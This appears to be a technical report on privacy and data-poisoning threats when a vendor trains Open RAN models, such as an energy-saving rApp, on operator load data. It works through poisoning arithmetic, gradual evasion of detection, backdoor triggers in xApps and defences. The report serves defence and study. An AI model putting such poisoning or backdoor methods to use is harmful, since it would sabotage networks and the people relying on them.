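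Removing real coordinates and dates from location data doesn't help much either. Mishra, Cunche and Arcolezi (2025), in *How Tough Is Location Anonymization?*, studied a public set of 100,000 GPS traces from Japan whose publishers had done this. They identified the city as Nagoya by comparing the density of the traces with the populations of ten large cities. They then matched unusually quiet weekdays with public holidays, which fixed the first day as 15 September 2019. Activity also dropped suddenly on day 27, when Typhoon Hagibis made landfall. With the real locations and dates restored, two points singled out about 97% of people, and home and workplace alone singled out 68%.

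GPS traces are more precise than most operator records, so the figures for antennas should be lower. *The Long Road to Computational Location Privacy* (2018) reports that the two most visited antenna sectors singled out 35% of users, and the top three singled out 85%. Linking a unique trace to a name still takes outside knowledge, but a vendor employee who is curious about a neighbour or a celebrity may already have it. *Revealing urban area from mobile positioning data* lists the D4D challenge, which gave researchers mobile phone data, among releases whose anonymisation proved inadequate.

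*A survey of results on mobile phone datasets analysis* (2015) describes one remedy, which is to give each person a new code at regular intervals. Weekly codes leave an attacker with fewer data points per code. But someone with a distinctive home and workplace would be easy to follow from one week's code to the next.

The same caution applies to radio measurements that contain no location field. Adharapurapu and colleagues warn that throughput and delay for individual phones, together with cell identifiers and times, can be enough to reconstruct a person's movements. An operator should treat such measurements as location data, and they may also count as location data under privacy law.

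### Sending less data

The simplest protection is to leave fields out. *Security and Privacy Implications of 3GPP AI/ML Services for 6G* (Sarikaya and Schott, 2025), a draft for the internet standards body IETF, says that the core network should determine what an outside application needs and avoid exposing the rest. The energy-saving rApp needs a code for each cell, the week, the hour, the load and the code of the coverage cell beneath it, but not site names or coordinates. Load patterns can still reveal where a coded cell is, though. Mishra and colleagues confirmed their dates partly from crowds at an exhibition hall, and a cell whose load jumps whenever the local football team plays at home would be just as easy to place.

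Aggregation hides individuals only when each figure combines many people's activity, as the hourly load of a busy cell does. At 3 a.m. a rural cell may serve a single household, and its load then shows whether someone is awake. The operator could withhold any figure based on fewer than, say, ten phones, but those figures cover the quiet hours that the rApp is meant to find, and each one withheld is another blank for the vendor's cleaning code to handle. The operator could also send 84,000 averages in place of the 3.36 million records, but in the simplest version of the rApp those averages are the model, so the operator would have done the training itself.

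Synthetic data are invented records that a program generates to resemble real ones, and they are useful for testing code and for a vendor's first experiments. If the generator copies the real data too closely, it may reproduce actual records, and if it copies them too loosely, it leaves out the traffic peaks on stadium nights that a load model most needs to predict. In earlier work that Sana and colleagues cite, a model trained on synthetic telecom data to predict which customers would leave scored 87.1% on a measure that combines missed leavers and false alarms. That score measures how useful the data are, so an operator would need a separate test for leaks.

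Confidential computing protects data while a program is using them. The processor keeps the working memory encrypted and isolated, even from the machine's owner, and can prove to an outsider which program is running. This would suit a vendor that trains in a rented cloud, because the cloud provider could not read the load records. It might also settle the dispute over trade secrets, since the vendor's code could process the operator's data in a protected area that neither company can open. The operator must still check what the program is allowed to output, because confidential computing does not stop a program from copying records into its results.

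Homomorphic encryption lets a computer calculate on encrypted records without decrypting them, but according to Adharapurapu and colleagues, the encrypted data can be 100 to 1,000 times larger than the original. At that ratio, the 67-megabyte export would grow to between 6.7 and 67 gigabytes. Training also requires refreshing the encryption during long calculations, which takes from hundreds of milliseconds to several seconds each time. An operator could justify this overhead for training only if its data were very sensitive.

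### Differential privacy

These methods control who sees the records. Differential privacy limits what anyone can learn about a single record from a result, whoever receives it. The method adds random noise to a computation M, which may be one query or an entire training run. M is differentially private if the following holds for any two data sets D and D′ that differ in one record, and for any set S of possible results:

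P[M(D) in S] ≤ e^ε · P[M(D′) in S] + δ

P stands for probability. The privacy budget, ε, limits how much one record may change the probability of a result, so a smaller ε means more privacy. δ is a small allowance for cases where that limit fails, and Sana and colleagues set it at 0.00001.

With ε = 1, e^ε is about 2.72. If a result has a 10% probability without a certain record, including the record can raise that probability to at most 27.2%, plus δ, or lower it to no less than about 3.7%. An attacker who initially thinks D and D′ are equally likely can become at most 73% sure which one is real. That maximum rises to 99.3% at ε = 5 and above 99.99% at ε = 10. *Differential Privacy in Federated Learning* (2025) reports that a guide from NIST, the US standards institute, treats ε of 1 or less as strong privacy. Deployed systems commonly use values between 2 and 10, according to *DPMon* (Trevisan,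 2025).

Each prediction by the energy-saving rApp is an average of 40 loads, so changing one record from 0% to 100% moves it by 2.5 percentage points. The Laplace mechanism, a standard method, hides that change at ε = 1 by adding noise with an average size of 2.5 points. If a cell's true average is 26%, its noisy prediction then has a 4.5% chance of falling below the 20% threshold, so such a cell would be switched off by mistake in about one hour out of 22. At ε = 0.1, the noise has an average size of 25 points and the chance rises to 39%.

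Retraining makes this worse because each record stays in the 40-week window for 40 weekly updates, and the privacy budgets of successive releases add up, as Adharapurapu and colleagues explain. Forty updates at ε = 1 add up to ε = 40. To keep the total at 1, each update would have to use ε = 0.025, and the noise would average 100 points on a scale from 0 to 100. The operator could instead add noise to each record once and reuse the noisy copy. Retraining would then not add to the total, but every average would still have a typical error of about 22 points.

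#### Measured costs

In experiments on real traffic, accuracy also depended on the size of the group. Trevisan applied differential privacy to a week of traffic from a campus with about 21,000 students and staff. About 8% of users had visited Wikipedia, and a query for that share had negligible error at ε of 1 or more. Only about 0.2% had visited a physics forum, and a stable answer required ε of at least 5. This is the intended behaviour, since a visit to a rare site reveals more about a person, but an operator that wants a model to recognise rare faults would face the same difficulty.

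Sana and colleagues found that applying differential privacy during training had little effect on accuracy. With ε = 1, the accuracy of their federated churn model fell from 91.95% to 91.61% on the larger data set and rose from 79.03% to 80.03% on the smaller. They ran each experiment with a single random seed, so differences of this size may be due to chance. A more serious problem is that their published procedure sets ε afresh in each of 20 training rounds, which by simple addition could bring the total privacy budget to 20. Finer accounting may give a lower total, but the experiment doesn't establish that a total ε of 1 lowers accuracy by a third of a percentage point.

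Where the noise is added also affects accuracy. *Cellular Traffic Prediction via Byzantine-robust Asynchronous Federated Learning* (2025) describes a design in which each participant adds noise to its own traffic data before training. Adharapurapu and colleagues recommend adding it to the model updates instead, which they say usually preserves more accuracy.

#### What it leaves unprotected

The guarantee covers one record, and in the load data a record is one cell in one hour. A subscriber who is at home every evening contributes to hundreds of records, so the protection for that person is much weaker than ε suggests. Trevisan avoids this by first combining each user's activity into one figure, so each record represents one person.

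Differential privacy seems poorly suited to hiding network plans and trade secrets, although Adharapurapu and colleagues include antenna configuration and physical topology among the data it suits. Each cell has 168 × 40 = 6,720 load records, and limiting the influence of any one of them gives almost no protection to all of them together. The operator could count a whole cell as one record, but then the results would have to be nearly the same whether or not the cell existed, and no rApp could use them to decide when to switch that cell off. A competitor also mostly wants the broad pattern of busy and quiet districts, which differential privacy preserves by design.

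### How a trained model leaks data

Deleting the training copy doesn't remove the information the model has retained from it. Adharapurapu and colleagues count leaks of training data through models among the most significant privacy threats in an Open RAN. They describe a case in which an outside company trains a model on shared data and the model is then passed to someone the data's owner doesn't trust.

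In membership inference, an attacker works out whether a particular record was in a model's training data. *An Early Experience with Confidential Computing Architecture for On-Device Model Protection* (2025) describes the usual method. The attacker collects similar data and trains a "shadow" model on part of it. Because the attacker knows which records were used, they can train a second program to distinguish the model's responses to those records, which are often more confident, from its responses to other records. They then submit the record in question to the real model and run the second program on the response. Access to the model's internals makes the attack more accurate, so a vendor that delivers its model as a readable file gives an attacker more information than one that only answers queries.

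The attack also needs less computation than it used to. Strong versions required hundreds of shadow models. In *Imitative Membership Inference Attack*, Du, Chen and colleagues (2025) train a small number of models to imitate the target closely, and get better results with less than 5% of the computation.

The harm from membership inference depends on what membership reveals. *A Critical Review on the Effectiveness and Privacy Threats* (2026) argues that the attack threatens privacy only if the attacker learns something new, and that they learn nothing if the data cover everybody. By that standard, the energy-saving rApp is safe, since anyone would assume that all 500 cells are in its training data. But if a model is trained only on subscribers with unpaid bills, membership would reveal the debt. IBM's *AI Risk Atlas* (2025) warns that competitors can also use membership inference to learn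 how a model was trained. A rival that knows some of an operator's load figures could use it to find out whether the operator uses the same vendor.

Model inversion means reconstructing training data, or typical examples of it, from a model's parameters or answers. The simplest energy-saving model is a table of average loads for every cell and hour, so an attacker can read typical loads directly from it. They can also work out individual records. If a cell's average is 14% and the attacker knows that 39 of its 40 records add up to 540, the missing one must be 40 × 14 − 540 = 20%. Weekly updates reveal more. If the average rises from 14% to 14.5%, the newest record must be 20 points higher than the one that dropped out of the window. A neural network mixes its training data far more thoroughly, so inversion takes more work and usually gives a less exact result.

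An operator can test a model for leaks by running membership inference against it before anyone else receives it, which Adharapurapu and colleagues recommend as a check on differential privacy. A successful attack proves that there is a leak, but a failed one doesn't rule one out, since a better attack may appear within a year.

### When a rival buys the model

A vendor rarely trains a new model from scratch for each customer. In transfer learning, which Sarikaya and Schott describe as a coming feature of mobile networks, a developer adapts a model trained for one task to a related one, using much less new data. If the vendor trains a base model on operator A's records and adapts it for operator B, then B benefits from what the model learned from those records without ever seeing them. Deleting the records doesn't prevent this, nor does a test that finds no leaks. Federated learning doesn't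 prevent it either, because its purpose is to produce a shared model.

Whether A should object depends on what it gets in return. Its own rApp probably contains lessons from the vendor's earlier customers, and an operator that refuses all reuse can hardly expect to benefit from what the vendor learns elsewhere. Small operators tend to gain from reuse because they receive more experience than they contribute. A market leader may be paying to help its competitors catch up. It could ask for a lower price or a head start of a year or two, or allow reuse only in countries where it doesn't compete.

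B also takes a risk, because the base model has learned patterns specific to A's network. If A's network is unusually quiet at night, the model may underestimate B's loads until training on B's own records corrects it. B should therefore ask what kinds of network the base model was trained on, although the vendor may be unable to answer fully without revealing information about A.

The vendor can reduce both problems by separating the model into a shared part and a part for each customer. The shared part might contain the typical weekly load pattern of a suburb, while the customer's part, which contains the loads of actual cells, never leaves that customer's systems. The contract then has to specify which data the vendor may use to train the shared part.

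### Choosing for the energy-saving rApp

For the simplest version of the rApp, training inside the operator's environment is the best choice. An ordinary laptop can average 3.36 million numbers in seconds, so computing costs are negligible. Each prediction uses only the cell's own history, so data from other networks wouldn't improve it. The vendor gives up little, because averaging is not a trade secret.

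If the rApp must also predict loads for new cells or unusual weather, the vendor needs varied data. The operator could then export one set of relabelled loads for development and retrain the finished model on its own systems, so the vendor gets examples without a permanent feed. If the rApp needed the locations of individual phones, a hosted workspace would be safer than any export, because just a few location points can single out a person.

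A small operator with no data scientists may have no practical alternative to training in the vendor's cloud. It can still send only the five fields the rApp needs, replace the cell names with codes, and require the vendor to delete each record after 40 weeks.

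## How a vendor's environment can alter training data

Replacing cell names with codes and sharing fewer fields limit what a vendor can learn from the load records. The figures can still change on the vendor's computers, which the operator usually can't monitor, and a few changed figures can be enough to cause a cell to be switched off.

### From exported record to trained model

A single record might show that one coded cell had a load of 24% from 3 to 4 a.m. on Tuesday of week 17. At the vendor, the record passes through a pipeline, the chain of programs that turns raw data into a model, and it can change at every step.

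The pipeline first stores the record in a file or database. Anyone whose account can write to that storage can replace the 24 with a 2, and a faulty script can do the same by accident. OWASP's *Development-time threats*, a guide from a software security non-profit, lists storage and transfer as separate places where an attacker can change data. It also notes that programmers normally test with invented data, but a model has to learn from real records. The valuable data therefore sit in the development environment, which companies often protect less carefully than their live systems.

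The next step, cleaning, can lead the rApp to switch off a busy cell if it fills blanks with zeros, as in the earlier example, or filters out unusual values. A cell beside a stadium might have a load of 15% on 36 of 40 Tuesday evenings and 95% on the four match nights. The average is 23%, so the rApp keeps the cell on. If the filter discards the four match nights as faulty readings, the average falls to 15% and the rApp switches the cell off every Tuesday evening, including during matches.

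Some models also need people to add labels, which are the answers the model should learn to give. The energy-saving example doesn't need this step because the recorded load is the answer. A fault-finding model may need people to mark thousands of past alarms as "fault" or "harmless", and the vendor may hire another company to do this. The O-RAN ALLIANCE lists deliberate mislabelling as a separate threat.

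Feature code then calculates the model's inputs, such as the hour of the week or whether a day is a public holiday. If a British operator exports local time and the vendor's code reads it as universal time and converts it to local time, every summer record shifts by an hour. The stored figures remain correct, so comparing the vendor's file with the operator's copy would not reveal the error. The O-RAN ALLIANCE requires secure "sanitization, and transformation" of data, which roughly correspond to cleaning and feature code.

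The vendor may also mix in records from other customers, public data or synthetic data. Two operators can define "load" differently. One may record the share of radio capacity in use, while the other records the number of connected phones as a share of the maximum. Some outside data sets contain only web addresses that point to the data, and the content at an address can change after someone has checked it. OWASP gives the example of LAION-400M, a list of links to images. A vendor that pulls weather forecasts or event calendars from the web takes a similar risk.

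OWASP lists a supplier that trains the model and delivers it finished as one place where poisoning can happen. When an operator's vendor does the training, all the steps above fall under that single entry.

### When the model's decisions become its data

Retraining adds another way for records to change, because the energy-saving rApp affects the loads it learns from. A capacity cell that is off carries no traffic, so its counter reports zero or no value.

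After a quiet summer, a capacity cell beside a university might have a 40-week average load of only 19% for a given hour, so the rApp switches it off for that hour. When students return in autumn, the counter still reads zero because the cell is off. If the zeros enter the training data, the average falls by about half a point a week. If the cleaning code drops them as blanks, the prediction relies on increasingly old records, and after 40 weeks none are left. In both cases, the rApp gets no data showing that the cell is needed again. The vendor can avoid this by estimating the missing load from traffic on the coverage cell beneath, or by leaving the capacity cell on in occasional weeks to measure it.

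An attacker can exploit the same loop. *Mapping the rApp Attack Surface* (Riggio, 2026) describes a malicious rApp that misreports network performance. The controller's own models then produce gradually worse policies, though no single policy looks malicious. NIST's taxonomy of attacks on machine learning (2025) gives an industrial example. Systems that detect attacks on factories often retrain on data from the running plant to account for slow changes in its equipment. An attacker who feeds in false sensor signals during retraining can teach the detector to accept a later attack as normal.

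### Four causes

Many wrong records are honest mistakes, including every case described so far in which someone misread a blank, a match night or a clock. OWASP places accidental false data outside the scope of security, but an operator can't separate error from attack so easily, since it may see only that a cell is off and has to investigate to find out why. Honest errors tend to follow a pattern, such as affecting every summer record or every blank, and the people who made them usually have no reason to hide the logs.

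A dishonest employee of the vendor already has an account and a reason to open the data. The motive could be a bribe, a grudge or commercial gain. If the operator pays the vendor a share of the energy saved, lower load figures lead to more switch-offs and a higher fee. The O-RAN ALLIANCE lists the threat of an internal attacker who uses authorised access to poison training data or models stored in the SMO. But if the employee alters the data after they reach the vendor, the operator's SMO logs would show only a normal export.

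An intruder may steal such an account or corrupt software the vendor uses. OWASP points out that data-processing libraries and training frameworks run inside the development environment, so a malicious one can reach the training data without anyone logging in. Riggio distinguishes a malicious vendor from an honest one whose build pipeline an outsider has taken over. In both cases the rApp arrives through the proper channel and the platform's access checks work as designed, so the operator can't tell from the package which kind of vendor supplied it. Afterwards, however, an honest vendor has every reason to help find the intruder.

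Riggio also writes that O-RAN specifications do not require cryptographic signing of rApps, but this appears out of date, since vendors must now sign their applications. Even so, a signature would not reveal poisoned training data.

The fourth cause is a data set or pre-trained model that was already poisoned when the vendor obtained it, so a vendor can deliver a poisoned model even if it runs its own environment well. OWASP describes supply chains in which one company trains a base model, another adapts it, and a third labels some of the data.

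### Eight records out of 3.36 million

The 40 records for one cell on Tuesdays at 3 a.m. average 24%, so the cell stays on. Someone now picks eight records that also average 24% and lowers each of them to 2%:

(32 × 24% + 8 × 2%) ÷ 40 = 19.6%

The prediction is below the 20% threshold, and the rApp switches the cell off every Tuesday at 3 a.m.

Eight records are about 0.00024% of the training set. Only one of the 84,000 predictions has changed, by 4.4 percentage points, so the average error changes by at most 4.4 ÷ 84,000, or about 0.00005 percentage points. An operator that judges the model by its overall accuracy would not notice the difference.

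The number of records an attacker has to change depends on how close the prediction is to the 20% threshold. If a cell-hour averages 21%, lowering three typical records to 2% is enough to bring the average below the threshold. If it averages 40%, the attacker has to lower 22 records, more than half of the total. An operator can find the most exposed cell-hours by sorting its predictions by their distance from 20%.

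Switching off one lightly loaded cell at 3 a.m. might not inconvenience anyone. The damage grows if several capacity cells that share a coverage cell are switched off together. For example, if the coverage cell has a load of 30% and four capacity cells of the same capacity each have a load of 24%, switching off all four would leave the coverage cell to carry 30% + 4 × 24% = 126% of its capacity. This would take 32 changed records, and the export includes the map of which cells lie above which.

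Poisoning about 0.001% of the data can cause failures in much larger models too, according to Vassilev's presentation on generative AI.

### Poisoning as a two-level problem

A bug could have produced the same eight low figures. In a poisoning attack, however, someone chooses the changes to the training data for their effect on the finished model. Researchers describe that choice as one optimisation problem nested inside another.

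Let D′ be the training data after the attacker's changes, θ the model's parameters, and L the error that training is meant to reduce. Let A measure how well the finished model serves the attacker.

- Inner level, the training: θ*(D′) is the θ that makes L(θ, D′) as small as possible.
- Outer level, the attack: among the changes within reach, choose the D′ that makes A(θ*(D′)) as large as possible.

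The attacker influences the prediction only indirectly. *Defending Against Beta Poisoning Attacks in Machine Learning Models* (2025) explains that the attacker's score depends on the poisoned data only through the model that someone else trains on them.

In the energy-saving example, the inner problem has an exact solution, because the average of the 40 records minimizes the squared error. In the outer problem, the attacker tries to bring that average below 20% by changing as few records as possible. The attacker can solve this by calculating a few averages. Changing seven records to 2% gives 20.15%, which is too high, and changing eight gives 19.6%.

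No exact formula gives the result of training a neural network, so testing a change to the data properly means training the network again. According to *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (2020), early attacks worked only on models whose training problem had an exact solution, and a 2017 method extended them to neural networks by approximating the training with a few steps. The same survey treats other poisoning methods as shortcuts to the two-level problem of choosing poisoned data based on how a model trained on it will behave. *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (2025) describes the direct approach as a loop in which the attacker trains a model on the poisoned data, uses the result to improve the poison, and repeats. The computation this requires gives the operator some protection, though less against an attacker who can use the vendor's training computers.

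In the outer level, the limit to changes "within reach" of the attacker matters most for defence. An attacker who can edit only one cell's records, or only the newest week, has fewer options than one who can edit everything. Removing write access from an account makes the attacker's problem harder, even if nobody knows which attack to expect.

Privacy measures can help or hinder the attacker. NIST lists differential privacy as a proposed defence because it limits how much any one record can affect the result. But *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* cites an attack that hid poisoned data in the noise added for privacy. If the operator added noise to each load record at ε = 1, the noise would average 100 points in size and would hide a change of 22 points.

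### Models that share parameters across cells

The simple average gives each cell-hour its own parameter, so the eight changed records affect only one prediction. Most machine-learning models use the same parameters for many cells, so a few changed records have less effect on predictions for their own cell but also affect predictions for others.

Both effects appear if each prediction in the example instead gives equal weight to the cell's own average and the average of a group of 100 similar cells, all at about 24%. The eight changed records lower the cell's own average to 19.6% but barely move the group's, so the prediction is about 21.8% and the cell stays on. The other 99 predictions each fall by about 0.02 percentage points.

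If the attacker makes the same eight changes in each of the other 99 cells, the group average falls by almost 4.4 points. The prediction for the remaining cell then falls by about 2.2 points, even though its own records are unchanged. If that prediction was 22%, the cell switches off, and an investigator who checked only its records would find nothing wrong. The attack now takes 792 changed records and also switches off the other 99 cells, so it would be much easier to notice.

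A neural network is less predictable because a record's influence depends on which other records the network treats as similar. Eight unusual records may have almost no effect among thousands that describe similar situations. If they describe a rare situation, such as a ferry port at night, they may be most of the network's training data on it. The eight-record calculation shows how few records can be enough in a simple model, but it can't be used to estimate the number for a more complex one.

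### General degradation, targeted errors and backdoors

NIST classifies poisoning attacks by the attacker's goal. One type, availability poisoning, makes the model worse overall until it is useless. If someone shuffled the hours in the load records, for example, cells would switch off at noon and run empty at night. Such attacks usually show up in ordinary accuracy figures.

Targeted poisoning changes the predictions for a few chosen cases and leaves the rest unchanged, as the eight records do. NIST also describes a version aimed at a whole group, such as all cells near hospitals, in which the number of poisoned records grows with the size of the group. This version requires little knowledge of the model, and NIST cites a mathematical result showing limits on how well any defence can work against it.

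A backdoor is hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. The simplest energy-saving model can't contain one because it only looks up a cell and an hour. A neural network that also reads the past few hours of load could learn to predict a quiet night whenever an odd pattern appears. The attacker then has to produce that pattern in the live network, so a backdoor requires influence over both the training data and the later inputs. NIST notes that no other attack in the research literature needs both.

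OWASP uses "targeted data poisoning" as another name for a backdoor, which can make a contract or test report confusing. The eight-record attack is targeted but has no trigger, so it isn't a backdoor. It takes effect every Tuesday, so an operator might notice it by comparing the predictions with its own loads for that cell. A backdoor may never appear in a test, because tests mostly use normal inputs without the trigger.

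In clean-label poisoning, an attacker can change the training examples but not their labels. NIST says that clean-label backdoors typically need more poisoned examples than those where the attacker also controls the labels. An operator that labels its own alarms and lets the vendor handle only the measurements would therefore make a backdoor attack harder, though still possible.

### The O-RAN threat entries

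The O-RAN ALLIANCE's threat model divides data poisoning by how much the attacker knows, and has separate entries for the supply chain, model "skewing" and transfer learning. The table shows how the main threats apply to the energy-saving rApp.

| O-RAN entry | What the attacker does | Energy-saving example |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box poisoning | Feeds in false data from a compromised source, knowing only what goes into the model and what comes out | A hacked base station reports loads that are too low |
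| Grey-box poisoning | Queries the training database or the model to learn about the algorithm, then tailors the false data to it | A stolen account reveals that each prediction is an average of 40 records |
| White-box poisoning | Uses full knowledge of the algorithm and its settings, and can work slowly to avoid detection | An engineer lowers one record a week |
| Supply-chain poisoning | Corrupts a training data set so that the model learns something false | A data set that the vendor bought contains false night-time loads |
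| Supply-chain backdoor | Hides code in a model that stays dormant until a trigger appears | A pre-trained forecasting model contains hidden instructions |
| Skewing through data | Changes records or labels to make the model biased or less accurate | Someone lowers the loads of all rural cells |
| Skewing through feedback | Manipulates the feedback that improves the model in service | Someone deletes reports of overloads after switch-offs |
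| Transfer-learning poisoning | Poisons the data of a base model so that the fault carries over to models adapted from it | A base model underestimates suburban loads for every customer |
| Transfer-learning backdoor | Hides a trigger in the base model that still works after adaptation | A trigger works in the networks of several operators |

The supply-chain group also covers tampered hardware, insecure maintenance interfaces and weaknesses in third-party libraries.

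The threat model's entries overlap a good deal. Lowering eight load records at the vendor could count as white-box poisoning, supply-chain poisoning or skewing through data. An operator that uses the model as a checklist should therefore record where each change could happen and who could make it, since the entries' titles don't always indicate this. Of the three SMO entries on poisoning, one covers an insider who alters training data or models stored in the SMO, and the other two cover outsiders who corrupt external AI data or external enrichment information before the SMO uses it. A vendor employee who edits the vendor's own copy of the data is an insider working outside the SMO, so none of the three entries fits exactly.

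The O-RAN ALLIANCE's description of a supply-chain backdoor as dormant malicious code is also too narrow. In the backdoors that NIST describes, the model can learn its response to the trigger from poisoned examples. The model file then contains only ordinary parameters, so a scan for malicious code would not detect the backdoor.

Version 9 of the threat model, published in July 2026, refines which assets some AI threats affect. The O-RAN ALLIANCE mentions no new poisoning entries in its summary of the changes.

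### Why the vendor's engineer has the white-box view

How much an attacker knows depends largely on their position in the network. Someone with a few hundred phones doesn't know how the model works, but they can generate traffic at 3 a.m. and raise a cell's load, which might keep the cell on and waste electricity. They can't remove other people's traffic, so they can't use this method to switch off a busy cell.

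3GPP considered outside attackers of this kind in its 2022 draft *Study on the security aspects of Artificial Intelligence (AI)/Machine Learning (ML)*. In one use case, which closely resembles the energy-saving rApp, cells may switch off when expected traffic falls below a fixed threshold. 3GPP warned that poisoning could give an attacker a "control knob" for the network's energy use, load distribution and handling of moving phones. But the attacker would not know which algorithm the network uses and might have no way to tell whether the attack had worked. 3GPP left countermeasures to the companies that build the models, because the effect of poisoning depends on the algorithm.

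An engineer in the vendor's training environment has none of these difficulties. They can read the code and see that it averages 40 records. They know the 20% threshold because the vendor built the rApp around it. They can also solve the two-level problem by trial and error on the real system, changing some records, running the training and checking the result before anyone else sees it.

If the operator sends a continuous feed, the engineer could also make the change gradually by lowering only the newest Tuesday record each week. The prediction would fall by 0.55 points a week, from 24% to 20.15% after seven weeks and 19.6% after eight, which looks much like a seasonal change. Once the cell is off, its counter reports zero, and the feedback problem described earlier can keep it off even if the engineer stops altering the records.

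The white-box assumption is that an attacker has full knowledge of the system. NIST calls this assumption very strong and says that researchers use it mainly to test systems against the worst case. That is fair for an attacker on the internet, but when a vendor trains the model, several people have this knowledge as part of their jobs.

Not every employee has this knowledge, though. A large vendor may have one team that prepares data and another that writes the training code, so a dishonest member of the first team knows less and is closer to the grey-box position. OWASP recommends keeping data preparation and training in separate areas with separate access rights, which also lets the vendor recheck records as they enter the training area. In a company of ten people, the same person may do both jobs. An operator could also choose its own switch-off threshold and not tell the vendor, but an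 engineer could allow for this by lowering the loads further than necessary.

### Changing the data, the code or the finished model

Someone in the training environment can get the same result without changing any records. They could add a line to the training code that reduces the average for one cell, or open the finished model, in the simplest version a table of 84,000 numbers, and replace 24 with 19.6. OWASP uses "data poisoning" only for changes to the data and treats direct changes to the parameters, code or configuration as a separate threat. The O-RAN ALLIANCE also has separate entries for poisoning the parameters, the learning algorithm and the inference algorithm, which is the code that uses the model in service.

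How long a change lasts depends on what was altered. An edit to the finished table disappears at the next retraining unless the attacker repeats it. An altered record normally remains until it drops out of the 40-week window. A changed line of code affects every new version until someone finds it.

They also leave different evidence. If the operator has kept an identical copy of the export, it can have the model trained again in three ways and compare the results with the delivered prediction of 19.6%:

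| What someone changed | Vendor's code, vendor's data | Vendor's code, operator's copy | Independent code, operator's copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight records | 19.6% | 24% | 24% |
| The training code | 19.6% | 19.6% | 24% |
| The finished model | 24% | 24% | 24% |

Checking the vendor's data alone would catch only the first kind of change, and rerunning the vendor's own process would catch only the third. None of the three reruns would reveal a change to the inference code. If someone raised the threshold in that code from 20% to 25%, the cell would switch off even when the model correctly predicted 24%.

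The comparison is this simple only because averaging gives the same answer every time. Training a neural network usually involves random choices, such as the starting parameters and the order of the records, so two untampered runs produce slightly different models. NIST lists the random number generator among the code an attacker might modify. To make a rerun comparable, the vendor has to keep the random seed (the number that fixes those choices), the versions of all its software and the exact data used for each release.

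## What experiments and incidents show about poisoned network models

If the model is a table of averages, changing eight records can switch off a cell. For neural networks, researchers have to measure the effect by experiment. They use "poisoning" both for altering the data a model learns from, which an engineer in a vendor's training environment could also do, and for altering the measurements a finished model receives in service. Only the experiments on training data are directly relevant to what can go wrong at a vendor.

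### A backdoored xApp

Lacava, Maxenti and colleagues (2025), in *How to Poison an xApp*, trained an xApp with a backdoor and ran it on a working controller. The xApp divides a base station's radio capacity among three slices, which are portions of the network for different kinds of traffic: mobile broadband, sensors and other machines, and services that can't tolerate delay. The base station has 50 blocks of capacity, and the model chooses among 21 ways of dividing them. It learns by reinforcement learning, which means that it makes decisions during training and receives a numerical score, called a reward, for each one. The reward is higher when the slices get more of the capacity they request.

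The training data came from Colosseum, an emulator that passes real radio signals through simulated surroundings. The data set contains about 35.5 million observations from 73 hours of operation at seven base stations.

The attacker in this experiment is a vendor with full access to training. The attacker plants a trigger in a chosen share of the observations by setting the number of connected phones to 19 and the power headroom (how much more power a phone could use) to 15. The attacker also changes the rewards so that the model learns to give the broadband slice only 3 blocks whenever the trigger appears.

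Lacava and colleagues compared two ways of changing the rewards. TrojDRL always adds or subtracts a fixed amount. SleeperNets adjusts the rewards at the end of a training episode (a series of decisions), based on what happened during it. The table shows how often the trigger worked.

| Share of observations poisoned | SleeperNets | TrojDRL |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 3.1% | 0.6% |
| 1% | 90.4% | 0.5% |
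| 10% | 91.6% | 0.4% |
| 25% | 1.2% | 0.4% |

One percent of the data set is about 355,000 observations, so this attack needs far more changes than the one on the table of averages. More poison isn't always better. SleeperNets fails at 25%, and Lacava and colleagues are unsure why. The model may learn to ignore values that so often conflict with the rewards, or it may starve the slice all the time, and no operator would deploy a model that did that. Either way, an attacker has to find the right amount by trial and error.

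For the live test, the researchers installed an xApp on an open-source controller in Colosseum, with a single phone downloading data. Of the observations used to train the xApp, 10% were poisoned. The xApp gave the phone's slice about 30 blocks until the trigger appeared, 21 seconds into the test. It then cut the slice to 3 blocks, and the phone's download speed fell by 87% on average. The speed occasionally recovered briefly because about one in eleven triggered inputs had no effect.

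A backdoor also needs its trigger to appear in the live network. In the experiment, that meant altering measurements on their way to the xApp, which a vendor that only trains models can't normally do. Such a vendor could instead choose a trigger that occurs naturally, such as a cell with 19 phones. That number isn't unusual, although no cell in the emulator data had exactly 19 phones.

The researchers also tried a trigger of impossible values, such as a negative download speed, and it worked just as well. An operator could block this trigger by rejecting any value outside the possible range, but a trigger of 19 phones would pass the same check. The researchers tested no defences. They left for future work the case of an attacker who can change the data but not the model, which is roughly the access an employee in a vendor's data team has.

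### Filtering out the trigger

*ORAN-DEFEND* (Uddin, Lotfi and colleagues, 2026) studies an attacker who changes only training data and rewards, and tests a defence. It uses recordings from Colosseum and four kinds of backdoor, including TrojDRL and SleeperNets. TrojDRL had almost always failed against the 21-action xApp, but in this study it succeeded every time when the attacker altered the measurements without restriction.

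The easier task probably explains much of the difference. The xApp in this experiment can only maintain or degrade service quality, and TrojDRL placed the trigger in about half of all training episodes. No operator would buy an xApp with a "degrade" action, so the experiment is better evidence about the defence than about how easily an attacker could poison a real product.

The defence is a filter between the network and the xApp. The xApp reads eight measurements at each of 20 points in time, or 160 numbers in total. In normal operation, these numbers change together. For example, when the signal weakens, speed falls and errors rise. The filter learns the 20 main patterns in these changes from clean data and removes anything that doesn't fit them.

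When the trigger lay entirely outside the normal patterns, the filter restored the xApp's full performance against all four backdoors. When the attacker instead lowered speeds and raised error rates, which looks like ordinary poor reception, the filter recovered at most 22% of the lost performance against three of the four backdoors. An autoencoder, a neural network that rebuilds its input from patterns learned on clean data, recovered between 94% and 100%.

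The filter also needs clean training data. When a tenth of that data contained the attack, recovery from one of the backdoors fell from 99.9% to zero. An operator would therefore need a trusted test cell to provide clean data. Uddin and colleagues have not yet tested the filter on a live controller.

### False measurements after training

*Rogue Cell* (2025) describes an attack that uses false input data and does not tamper with training. Different companies run different cells in the network, and a traffic-steering xApp decides which cell should serve each phone based on figures that the cells report about themselves. One cell reports false figures to attract more phones. In a test that connected a network simulator to an open-source controller, this cell received 248.5% more phones than it would have with honest figures, or about 35 instead of 10. A detector that looked for suspicious reports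 was 99.2% accurate.

A software vendor doesn't have this kind of access unless it also runs cells. But the false reports become poisoned training data if the operator stores them and the vendor retrains its model on them.

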